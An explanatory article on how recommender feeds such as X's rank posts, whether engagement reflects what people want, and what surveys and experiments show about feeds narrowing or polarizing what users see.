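# Do recommender systems give people what they want, and do they narrow what people see?

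## How does a recommender system choose what to show?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a much larger collection, which may be posts on X or Facebook, videos on YouTube or TikTok, songs on Spotify, news stories, or goods in an online shop. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers mostly built these systems to predict ratings, such as how many stars a person would give a film. Today's large social platforms mostly predict engagement (clicks, likes, replies, shares, viewing time and other recorded behaviour), and they rank items by those predictions.

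Critics have two separate worries about ranking items by predicted behaviour. One is that behaviour may be a poor guide to what people want, so a feed based on it could serve them badly even when every prediction is right. The other is that fitting a feed to each person may narrow the range of sources, works and viewpoints they see. Both worries depend on the details of how the ranking works.

### From candidates to a score

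A platform has too many posts to run its best prediction model on all of them each time someone opens the app, so it starts with a search that takes less computation. This step, called candidate sourcing, collects hundreds or thousands of posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from strangers whose posts look promising given the user's past behaviour. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the version of the recommender that Twitter (now X) made public in March 2023, which gathered roughly 1,500 candidates, about half of them from followed accounts. A simple statistical model trimmed the pool. For each remaining post, a neural network then used several thousand facts about the user, the author, the post and past engagement to estimate separate probabilities that the user would reply to it, repost it, like it, open the author's profile, watch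 the video, or react against it.

A list of probabilities is not yet an order. To get one, the platform gives each action a weight and adds up:

$$S = \sum_a w_a \, p_a$$

Here $p_a$ is the predicted probability that this user takes action $a$ on this post, and $w_a$ is the weight of that action. The post with the highest $S$ goes to the top.

Suppose a platform counts only likes and replies, with a weight of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply. Post A is a photo of a friend's new dog. The model gives it a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, so it scores 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20. Post B is a jab at people who keep dogs in city flats, with a 0.03 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply, so it scores 0.03 + 0.50 = 0.53. The post that draws arguments ranks well above the dog photo, though the user is more than three times as likely to like the photo. Better predictions would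 not change this. Someone at the platform has to choose the weight for replies, and with these probabilities B ranks higher whenever that weight is above 1.75.

Li and Gao make the same distinction between forecasting how users will react and the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. They also note that when a ranker adds up weighted predictions, any action can substitute for any other at a fixed rate, so a post expected to get almost no replies can still rank high on likes and reposts alone. They rebuilt the 2023 ranker in a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election and measured how much exposure went to posts linking to low-credibility sites. Changing the weights did little to close the exposure gap between those posts and the rest, and sometimes widened it. The gap narrowed under a rule that held back posts unless the model predicted enough replies or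 quotes.

That result depends on the assumption that a reply reflects slow, careful thought. But people also reply when they are angry. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study which found that X's feed wrongly treated outrage as a sign of interest.

The platform also filters out posts that the user has already seen, that are too old, or that its safety systems have flagged. Some of this filtering happens before scoring and some after. The platform then re-orders the remaining posts so that one author does not fill the screen, and inserts advertisements.

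### X's published code

Most platforms do not publish their ranking code. X, the main exception, has published two different codebases that are easy to confuse.

The older release dates from March 2023, when the company was still called Twitter. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted that no major social media platform had previously published its engagement formula. The formula weighted a predicted reply at 13.5, a repost at 1.0 and a like at 0.5, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. However, Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* judged the release highly redacted and incomplete. X updated this code in 2025 to use its own language model, Grok, in moderation, labelling and ranking.

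The newer code appeared in an xai-org repository on 20 January 2026. Elon Musk promised to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). According to the repository's description, *X For You Feed Algorithm*, the system merges posts from followed accounts with posts from elsewhere on the platform and ranks them all with a model adapted from Grok. VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026) reported that the weights, the central numbers in the system, were initially withheld. The weights and the filtering code followed on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026; roughly, "Copying a link is worth 40 times a like").

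The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains how the August code builds a feed. Its author read the repository with the help of AI, which calls for some caution, but Social Media Today gives the same main weights from a Business Insider reporter's separate reading. On each fresh request, the system gathers a few thousand candidates, scores them, keeps 50 and shows 35. The extra 15 replace posts that fail a final safety check. The model makes about sixty predictions per post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report to the moderators −234. Each expected second of viewing adds 0.004.

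Those last weights multiply predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received, so the popular claim drawn from them, that one report cancels 468 likes, is wrong. Reports are rare, so their predicted probabilities are tiny and need a large weight to affect the score. X's August weights for likes and replies have the same 1 to 10 ratio, so the two invented posts stay in the same order, with the dog scoring 0.10 and the jab 0.265. But if the model estimated a chance of about 1 in 900 that this user would report the jab, its score would fall to zero.

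Several adjustments follow the sum, and they bear directly on how varied the feed is:

- Further posts by the same author lose value. The first keeps its full score, the second 62.5% of it, the third 43.75%, and so on towards a floor of 25%.
- Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score. So do replies and reposts by accounts the user does follow.
- One post from a small account with few views so far may get a lift to around position 15 or 16, so that new authors have some way in.
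- A final selection step trades score against similarity, passing over posts that are too like others already chosen.

X keeps adjusting how it ranks posts. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* that in July 2026 X began to favour posts between people who follow each other. The August code does this by raising the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by mutual follows. The boost therefore depends on the model's estimate of how likely the user is to reply.

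By early December the like weight had gone from 0.5 to 0.708, and the penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, passing through three other values on the way. These figures come from Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*placeholder

*Correction: the paragraph above broke off at a faulty source marker. This replaces it:*

Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's AI-assisted reading of each release, reports that by early December the like weight had risen from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty for a predicted tap on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72, with three other values in between. The update also describes new labels meant to remove reply points from posts that fish for replies. One switch in that process is missing from the public code, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule is active.

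An anonymous guide to the August release, *What's missing*, lists more important gaps: the trained numbers of the live model, the prompts for the system that labels posts, several cut-offs for harmful content, and the advertising auction. Without the trained numbers, nobody outside X can calculate the probabilities needed to score a real post for a real user.

Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, met the same obstacle in the older code. Working back from the finished timeline, they traced each decision through about 615,000 lines and found 13 places where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out of the release. The parts that decide filtering and ranking were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs.

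### Three senses of what people want

The score formula is based on revealed preference, which is what an observer infers a person wants from what they do. Stated preference is what the person says they want when asked. Reflective preference is what the person would want for themselves after informed, unhurried thought.

What people want after reflection can differ from both what they do and what they first say they want. Suppose a man spends an hour on a video app every evening after work, watching clips of home repairs going wrong. That is his revealed preference. When asked what he would like to see, he says Spanish lessons. If he looked through a month of his viewing on a free Sunday and noticed how late he had been going to bed, he might decide that he wants twenty minutes of the repair clips, because they make him laugh and he is tired, and that he was never going to learn Spanish from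 his phone at ten at night.

Platforms can log behaviour very cheaply. Surveys try users' patience, and few people answer them. Researchers can't measure reflective preference directly and can only approximate it, for instance by asking people later whether they regret the time they spent. These categories overlap somewhat, since a tap on "not interested" is recorded behaviour but is close to a statement of preference.

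### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and polarization

The worry about narrowing predates the ranked feed. In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein feared that people who could choose all their own news would choose news they agreed with, miss the chance encounters and shared experiences that a democracy needs, and grow more extreme by talking only with like-minded people. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser extended the worry to software that chooses for people. He described how conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed because he clicked more often on his liberal friends' posts. He had not asked for this change, and Facebook had not notified him of it.

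A filter bubble is a narrowing of what someone sees, caused by personalised selection. It doesn't have to involve politics, so a feed that shows someone only gardening posts is a filter bubble. An echo chamber is a setting in which people mostly meet views like their own, whatever the cause. Even a village pub can be one, without any software.

Polarization concerns people's attitudes, whereas both of those terms concern what people see. It can mean that opinions move further apart. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and how warmly they feel towards the other. Narrow exposure might cause polarization, but that needs separate evidence, because a person can see many posts from the other side and like that side less with each one.

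### Comparison feeds, audits and experiments

How much a ranking algorithm amplifies a type of post depends on what the ranked feed is compared with, so a measure of amplification means little unless the comparison is named. Suppose 15 of every 100 posts in a user's ranked feed come from politicians. That figure alone doesn't show the algorithm's effect, since the user may follow many politicians. If politicians wrote 10 of every 100 posts in the same user's chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first), the ranking amplifies them by a factor of 1.5. If the comparison is instead a list of the platform's most popular posts, and politicians wrote 30 of every 100 of those, the ranked feed shows politicians half as often as the list does.

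The chronological feed is the usual baseline for comparison with a ranked feed, partly because it is easy to get. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling. But the chronological feed is not neutral, because it favours accounts that post often and leaves out posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Switching from a chronological to a ranked feed therefore usually changes both the pool of posts and their order.

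An audit examines what a system shows. Bekavac and Mayer list five kinds. Researchers can read the code, scrape the output, run "sock puppets" (fake accounts with scripted behaviour), run "carrier puppets" (whose activity, such as placing an advertisement, reaches real users), or ask volunteers to share their feeds. With sock puppets, researchers can make two accounts differ in only one respect, but the accounts have no friends or history, so their feeds may not resemble any real user's. Volunteers' feeds are real, but volunteers may not be typical users.

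Audits of output can show that a ranking favours some kind of content more than a comparison feed does on a given date. They cannot show why, and they do not measure how the content affects the people who see it. Reading source code might help explain the ranking, but auditors rarely do it. Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 audit studies in which only one inspected source code, and that one did not concern a recommender system. On X, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a refresh within three minutes can draw on the same stored pool of scored posts, so two samples taken that close together are not independent.

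To measure how a feed affects people, researchers can run a field experiment in which they randomly assign users to different feeds and, after some weeks, compare what the groups do, know or believe. Because assignment is random, a difference beyond chance comes from the feed and not from the kind of person who chooses it. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) summarises a field experiment that compared the ranked "For You" feed with a chronological one among nearly 5,000 X users. Turning the ranking on shifted political opinions, and the shift persisted after a return to the chronological feed. If effects can persist in this way, an experiment that only turns the ranking off may find no change among people whom the ranking had already influenced.

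Experiments of this kind also don't show what would happen if the platform changed the ranking for all its users and authors began to write for the new one. They change the feed for only a few thousand people, while everyone else keeps writing for the old ranking.

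## Why can clicks and viewing time misstate what people want?

A feed can be bad because of money, since a platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, whether or not they are glad they stayed. But *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a platform that cares only about its users' happiness can also serve them badly if it can observe only their behaviour.

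In their example, a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing, and the host refills it. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping the host would put the bowl somewhere else. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would probably have welcomed the refill. In every case the host sees a nearly empty bowl, which doesn't show whether the guest wants more.

### A user with two minds

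Kleinberg and colleagues split the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is on the screen. System 2 looks ahead and weighs up the visit as a whole. The user scrolls through a run of posts or videos, and four quantities describe what happens:

- $v$ is the average value of an item to system 2 while system 2 is still interested.
- $W$ is the outside option, meaning what the user would have gained by spending the same time on something else.
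- $q$ is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. The authors call this the content's span.
- $p$ is the probability that an item grips system 1, so that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. They call this moreishness, after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

The session has two phases. While system 2 is interested, the chance of having had enough after any item is $1-q$, so this phase lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, just as a one-in-five chance takes five tries on average to come up. Each of these items brings a net gain of $v-W$. Then system 2 is done, but the user leaves only when system 1 lets go. There is a probability $p$ of one surplus item, $p^2$ of a second, $p^3$ of a third and so on, which adds up to $p/(1-p)$. Surplus items are worth nothing to system 2, and each costs $W$ in time. Adding the phases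 gives

$$\text{expected length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{expected net utility} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{Wp}{1-p}$$

Both expressions match the paper's equations, though one sentence in the paper gives the chance of being done after each item as $q$, and the formulas need $1-q$. System 2 also decides whether to open the app. If the second expression is negative, the user stays away, and both length and utility are zero.

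When $v=2$, $W=1$ and $q=0.8$, System 2 wants five items on average, and they bring a net gain of 5. The table shows what happens as the content becomes more moreish and nothing else changes.

| $p$ | Surplus items | Expected length of a visit | Expected net utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | −4 |

The visit in the last row never takes place, because the user foresees the loss and doesn't open the app. So a platform that raises $p$ step by step will see session lengths of 5, 6, 9 and 10, and then no sessions at all. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only $p$ varies, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. They compare the sudden drop to going "cold turkey", and remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the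 heaviest users.

The drop depends on the generous assumption that users can accurately judge what a visit will be worth to them. Someone who expected $p=0.5$ but met $p=0.9$ would keep coming back and lose 4 each time, and the platform would get no warning.

### When engagement is a good guide

A platform can rarely change the moreishness of its content without also changing the content's value and span. Replacing lectures with celebrity gossip, for example, changes all three. Kleinberg and colleagues use the term content manifold for the set of combinations of $p$, $q$ and $v$ that a platform can reach by choosing different content. Whether maximising engagement serves the user depends on the shape of that set.

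If the changes a platform can make raise $v$ and $q$ while $p$ stays at zero, engagement and utility rise together, and the platform is right to treat longer sessions as better for the user. If the changes raise only $p$, engagement rises and utility falls, as in the table. Most real cases probably lie in between, since gripping videos are often better too. Suppose value rises with moreishness, so that $v = 2 + 0.8p$, with $W$ and $q$ as before. Utility then climbs from 5 at $p=0$ to 6 at $p=0.5$, where a visit lasts six items. Past that point, the overrun reduces utility by more than the extra value adds. A platform that maximised session length would push $p$ to about 0.9, where a visit lasts almost fourteen items and the user gains nothing. But removing everything moreish would also leave this user worse off than setting $p$ to 0.5.

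Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises utility, the engaging content is more moreish, or has a longer span and a lower value, or both. The second case can occur without any lapse of self-control. Suppose someone wants to fix a tap. Short, clear videos with value $v=3$ and span $q=0.5$ hold them for two items and give a utility of 4. A padded series with $v=1.5$ and $q=0.8$ holds them for five items and gives a utility of 2.5. A ranking based on viewing time will put the padded series first, even though system 2 was in control throughout.

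There is also a reassuring result. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising engagement is nearly as good for the user as maximising utility. More exactly, if $p$ never exceeds $\alpha$, and every $v$ lies within $\beta$ of some typical value $v_0$, then the user loses at most

$$2\beta T + \frac{\alpha(v_0+\beta)}{1-\alpha}$$

where $T$ is the expected session length with the content that is best for the user. With $\alpha=0.1$, $\beta=0.05$, $v_0=2$ and $T=5$, the loss is at most 0.73, out of a utility of about 5. A library of cookery lessons might meet these conditions. It is hard to believe that a general video app does.

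A platform cannot tell from session length alone which kind of content it has. A well-meaning outsider who built a browser extension to re-rank the feed would have the same trouble if it had only engagement data. Other behaviour can help. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the content is probably becoming more moreish. If many people leave as soon as the app suggests a break, they were probably staying because of system 1. Satisfaction surveys, covered in the next section, can provide a further check.

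### What a log of clicks leaves out

In the model, the platform measures engagement correctly, and the only uncertainty is what that engagement means for the user. A single signal can also be unclear for more ordinary reasons. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, imagines a user who scrolls past one video and stops on the next for twelve seconds. The record would be the same in any of six cases. The user may enjoy such videos. The video may only have been eye-catching, and the user may have no preference between the two, may have preferred the one they skipped, or may think both a waste of time and want something else entirely. The user may have watched it in order to hate it, or may not have been watching at all because their spouse had started talking to them.

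A post's position on the screen also distorts click counts. Suppose 100 people see the post at the top of a feed, but only 20 scroll down to the tenth. If 10 people click the top post and 4 click the tenth, the top post gets more than twice as many clicks, even though only 10% of the people who saw it clicked, compared with 20% for the tenth. A platform can estimate this effect by shuffling the order for a random sample of users. If it doesn't, the error can grow. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes the MusicLab experiment, in which participants chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. A few early downloads moved a song up the list, where more people found it. Songs' popularity varied widely between identical settings, and their quality, as measured in a control condition, predicted it poorly.

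Anger poses a different problem, because the person did see the post and chose to respond. The jab at city dog owners in the previous section outranked the dog photo because of its predicted replies, and an angry reply adds as much to the score as a friendly one. Lerman argues that the problem goes beyond the choice of weights. Fast, emotional reactions are more common than considered judgements and vary less between people, which makes them easier to predict, so a system trained to predict behaviour will come to favour content that provokes them.

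The argument is plausible, but predictability alone is not enough to make angry posts rise. A model can predict with high confidence that nobody will react to a post, and that post will score near zero. Angry posts rise only if angry reactions are also common and the platform gives them a positive weight, as X does with replies. Lerman's position paper draws on other people's studies and does not test how much of the effect comes from predictability itself.

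The platform also has no clicks for items it never showed a user, so it has to guess the user's interest in them, usually from the behaviour of people with similar records. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies how such guesses fail people with unusual tastes. The paper represents the platform's data as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. The system fills the gaps by keeping the strongest patterns in the table and discarding the weak ones, which add too little to justify learning them.

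Suppose 900 readers would each rate a thriller 5, and nine others like only one book of poems, which they would also rate 5. The strength of each pattern (its singular value) is the rating multiplied by the square root of the number of readers, which gives 150 for the thriller and 15 for the poems. If the system discards any pattern weaker than 20, it will estimate the nine readers' interest in the poems at zero and recommend the thriller to them. Some of them might read it because they were offered nothing better, and the log would then make the recommendation look correct.

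### Users who steer

Many people consider how their clicks will affect later recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested for this in 2023 with a music player they had built, and analysed the behaviour of 657 people. During the listening sessions, the player picked songs at random from the same pool for everyone and only the instructions varied, so differences in the recommendations could not explain differences in behaviour. The researchers told some participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and told the others that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, they also told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told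 the rest nothing about it.

People who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes on average than those who did not, skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. They seem to have been training the player instead of enjoying the music. Those who believed the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 among those who believed it tracked listening time.

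People may have just been doing what the instructions hinted at. Cen and colleagues point out that people in the listening-time group gave, on average, three fewer likes and dislikes than people told nothing, although the listening-time instructions never mentioned the buttons. This answers much of the concern about the descriptions of the algorithm. It is less clear that the promise of recommendations made people strategic, since it may just have made them pay more attention.

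Afterwards the researchers asked whether participants ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them in ordinary life. About 47% described doing so, but this figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions and the results varied a great deal. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted more punk. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to avoid a feed full of the same thing. If likes go up when a platform tests a new ranking, the increase may come from people who are pleased or from people who are trying to repair their feeds.

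*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) uses a theoretical model to examine whether users can steer a recommender towards what they want. In the model, system 2 decides whether to start an item and system 1 determines how long the user stays with it. One of the paper's examples is someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. If the singer's songs hold this person for ten minutes on average and calm music for four, a recommender that maximises listening time will keep favouring the singer unless the person turns down more than 60% of those offers. Each refusal means giving up a song they like, so refusing is worthwhile only for someone who looks far enough ahead.

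Shirali calculates how far, for the case in which other users' habits already incline the system towards the tempting item. Counted in recommendations, the user's horizon must be longer than

$$\frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

where $r_b$ is the reward from the item the user really wants and $r_a$ the reward from the tempting one. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the horizon must exceed five recommendations. If the singer is worth 9, it must exceed ten. Anyone who looks less far ahead accepts what the system offers, and so gives it more evidence that it chose well. A button that costs the user a little effort makes steering easier, because the user can then object to the singer without refusing so many songs. In the first of these cases, a signal that costs 1 shortens the required horizon from 5 to 3.9. The model assumes that the platform notices the signal and knows how each type of user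 behaves. Real users have to guess whether anyone is paying attention to the button.

Some people also choose what to interact with in order to help strangers. In an online survey of 100 platform users by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 said they had interacted with something, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. In the poetry example, if 100 of the thriller fans rate the poems 2 despite having no interest in them, the strength of the weaker pattern rises from 15 to about 24, which is enough for the system to keep it. The nine poetry readers then get their poems, and the thriller fans still get thrillers because they rate those 5. Fedorova and colleagues prove general conditions under which this works. The false rating must be high enough to lift the pattern over the cut-off, but lower than the helpers' ratings of their own favourites. In their model, the false ratings also raise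 total engagement, so a platform can benefit when users work against its algorithm.

They tested the idea on records from the book site Goodreads by retraining a recommender on data altered to simulate a campaign for ten neglected authors. Among 15 test readers who had shelved the book by Edwidge Danticat, one of those authors, the original system recommended it to one and the retrained system to 14. However, the simulated campaign enlisted 80% of the readers of the most popular books, which a real campaign is unlikely to achieve. The campaigners' ratings misrepresent their own tastes but help the system predict other people's more accurately. A platform that discarded every insincere click would lose that information.

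### The case for behavioural data

Platforms still have reason to rely on behaviour, partly because they have an enormous amount of data on it. Kleinberg and colleagues say that surveys yield orders of magnitude less, so for nearly every pairing of a user with a post, behaviour is the only evidence there is. They suggest keeping the behavioural data and using the scarce survey answers to find out where it can be trusted.

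Behaviour is also harder to fake in bulk than survey answers. Anyone can say in a survey that they love documentaries, but watching one can take two hours. Steering does distort the record, but distorting it for a whole platform takes a great many people or fake accounts acting together for some time. People scrolling alone also have little reason to impress a researcher. If someone says they want more foreign news but skips it every day for a year, their survey answer, rather than their behaviour, may be misleading.

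These advantages do not all belong to the same signals. A like takes one tap, so it is about as easy to fake as a survey answer. Viewing time is harder to fake, but it also grows when system 1 keeps someone scrolling. Decisions made outside the session to come back, delete the app or limit its use best avoid both problems. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their own screen time that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using them to the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. By setting limits, these people revealed a preference for less screen time, although their viewing time alone would have suggested they wanted more.

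### Which self counts?

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the person's actual preferences and that system 1 interferes with them. The model's results depend heavily on this assumption. The table gives no value to the pleasure that system 1 takes in a surplus item. If each surplus item instead gives enjoyment worth 0.5, the nine surplus items at $p=0.9$ add 4.5 to the visit and raise its net utility from −4 to 0.5, so a user who should have stayed away should now open the app. If the enjoyment is worth 1 or more per item, the overrun does no harm.

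Brown defends the priority of system 2 with an idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. People have first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, and second-order desires about which desires to have, such as wanting not to want one. For Frankfurt, people who act on desires they endorse act as themselves, while unwilling addicts are bystanders to what moves them. On this view, a ranking built from clicks will miss what matters most, because a click doesn't show whether the person endorses the desire behind it. Brown credits the economist Amartya Sen with a similar point from the 1970s, that an observer who sees somebody light a cigarette can't tell whether the smoker is content or ashamed.

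One objection is that reflective desires may not exist until someone asks about them. Psychologists have found that people construct some preferences only when asked. Brown imagines a lawyer who first realises that she wants to be a painter when a colleague asks whether she always saw herself in law. Had the colleague asked about teaching, she might have formed a different desire. Brown accepts that people partly create such desires, but replies that a good choice still depends on facts about the person, such as what company and what kinds of challenge suit them. This seems right, but it is also a reason not to always side with system 2, because reflection can get those facts wrong and behaviour is one way to learn them.

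One of Brown's cases is the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. If the suggestions reflected her behaviour, her behaviour revealed something she had not yet consciously recognised. The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who let algorithms tell them what they feel have given up the job of making up their own minds. Brown replies that the recommendations led House to question her sexuality, and that she reached her own answer rather than simply deferring to them.

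But a feed can also mislead people about themselves. Brown describes an imaginary woman, Farah, who thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim. She sees a stream of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women, concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and starts avoiding her relatives. The app may have chosen the posts because of her neighbourhood. Without an explanation of why a post appeared, she can't tell whether it reflects anything about her.

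Neither impulse nor reflection deserves automatic trust. Impulses can carry useful information and real pleasure, and people can flatter themselves when they reflect. Reflective (System 2) judgments deserve the most trust when people know their own habits, have had time to think, and are willing to give something up, as were the people who kept their screen limits for weeks. They deserve much less when they are only remarks to an interviewer, as when the man in the previous section said he wanted Spanish lessons. A platform would serve him better by following the decision he reached after looking back over his viewing.

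## What do users say about the feeds they are given?

Logs record what people do with a feed, but researchers have to ask people to find out whether they wanted it, and the answer depends heavily on the question. Researchers have asked people whether they want to see more tweets like the one in front of them, which values matter most to them in life, and what kind of feed they would choose. They have also observed what people do when they can limit their own use. The same person may seem satisfied on one measure and dissatisfied on another, since someone can enjoy most of the posts they see and still wish they had closed the app an hour earlier.

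### Rating single tweets

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, surveyed 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Participants installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed while hiding them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. They left out advertisements, mixed the two sets in random order, and asked about each tweet, including whether the participant wanted to be shown tweets like it. The mixing made it hard for a general dislike of algorithms to affect the ratings.

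The table gives the main differences between ranked and chronological tweets. The unit is the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely the answers about chronological tweets vary.

| Ranked compared with chronological | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Participant wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expresses | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader feels | +0.27 | +0.37 |

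To picture the effect sizes in the first row, suppose that people say "yes" to 50 of 100 chronological tweets, "no" to 25, and are indifferent to the other 25. A gain of 0.06 SD is then equivalent to five of the 100 moving up one step, for instance from indifference to "yes", and a loss of 0.18 SD to about fifteen moving down one step. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer than the chronological one, but participants liked it only very slightly more as a whole, and liked its political tweets noticeably less.

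The ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to their authors' opponents, both by 0.24 SD. Participants felt worse about the other political side after reading ranked tweets (−0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD).

Milli and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, and one of them failed. They expected the ranked feed to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that platforms test whether their rankings bring people back. Readers did report more happiness (0.12 SD), but they also reported more anger, sadness and anxiety. The ranking seems to have picked tweets that provoked both pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

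Participants judged the anger and hostility themselves, and they may have misread some authors. Milli and colleagues found the same pattern when they had the language model GPT-4 label the same tweets. A bigger worry is that the sample was younger and more Democratic than the Twitter users in a national election survey. In the sample, 53% were aged 18 to 34 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% in the survey. Rating twenty tweets in a questionnaire also differs from scrolling, where people skip what bores them.

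The ranking had also partly shaped the chronological baseline, because people often follow accounts after the ranking shows them a post, and authors learn to write what it rewards. The ranking's true effect on anger and hostility could therefore be larger than the figures in the table.

### A feed built from the answers

The researchers used the same ratings for a further test, which they had not registered in advance. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring of the twenty or so tweets each participant had rated. This feed contained more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's ranked feed. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

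But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side, and almost all of the drop in hostility from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side made up about the same share as before. Readers' opinions of the two sides were also about the same as under Twitter's ranking. These results are some evidence against a common concern about surveys, that people give answers that make them look good. If participants had mainly wanted to seem fair-minded, they would presumably have rejected attacks on their opponents too.

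Milli and colleagues contrast this with research on Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who found that ranking by engagement favoured posts from people's own racial or religious group, and that ranking by stated preference did so less. The usual explanation is that people favour their own group on impulse and correct for it when they stop to think. On politics, the Twitter users seem to have favoured their own side on purpose. If so, a feed that followed their deliberate wishes would be more one-sided than one that followed their clicks.

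That conclusion may depend on the pool of only twenty tweets, about half of which engagement ranking had chosen. A participant who would have welcomed a civil argument from the other side may not have had one to choose. The three-point scale also left many ties. If someone said yes to 13 tweets, the ten in their feed were picked at random. In a variant, the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility. At least within these small pools, this feed still gave people tweets they had asked for, but with far less hostile content than either original feed. It also no longer gave them more from their own side.

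### Values and amplification

Someone's opinion of a single tweet reveals little about what they care about in general. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) began with people's general values in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. In September and October 2024 they surveyed 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They asked about the 19 basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which include caring, tradition, humility and hedonism. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed.

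Epstein and colleagues then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed. Their measure of amplification therefore leaves out posts from accounts users didn't follow. Milli's comparison could not separate the choice of posts from the choice of accounts, because Twitter's ranked feed also included such posts.

To compare the values that people hold with those that X amplified, they used Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two lists are in the same order, −1 when one list reverses the other, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. With no ties,

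$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of values and $d_i$ is how many places apart value $i$ stands in the two lists. Suppose there were only four values. A user ranks them caring, nature, tradition, achievement, while the feed amplifies tradition most, then achievement, nature and caring. The values stand 3, 1, 2 and 2 places apart, the squares add up to 18, and the correlation is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8.

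The real figures were much milder. The correlation between people's own values and the values in posts from accounts they followed averaged 0.30, so people had mostly chosen accounts that suited them. The correlation between people's own values and the values X amplified from those accounts averaged −0.15. X most boosted posts that expressed conformity to rules, the security of society and tradition. It demoted posts about caring, dependability, concern for all people and protecting nature.

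A correlation of −0.15 is weak. The paper appears to compare each person's ranking of values with one set of amplification figures estimated across the whole sample. If so, the result means that X's algorithm favoured posts expressing values that many of its users ranked fairly low, not that it inferred each user's values and showed them the opposite.

The mismatch was larger for Democrats, with a correlation of −0.23, than for Republicans, at −0.04. The two groups had been equally good at following accounts that matched their values, so the difference arose in the ranking. A second study, also registered in advance, again found a gap between the parties, with correlations of −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. It did not confirm that the ranking ran against Republicans' values.

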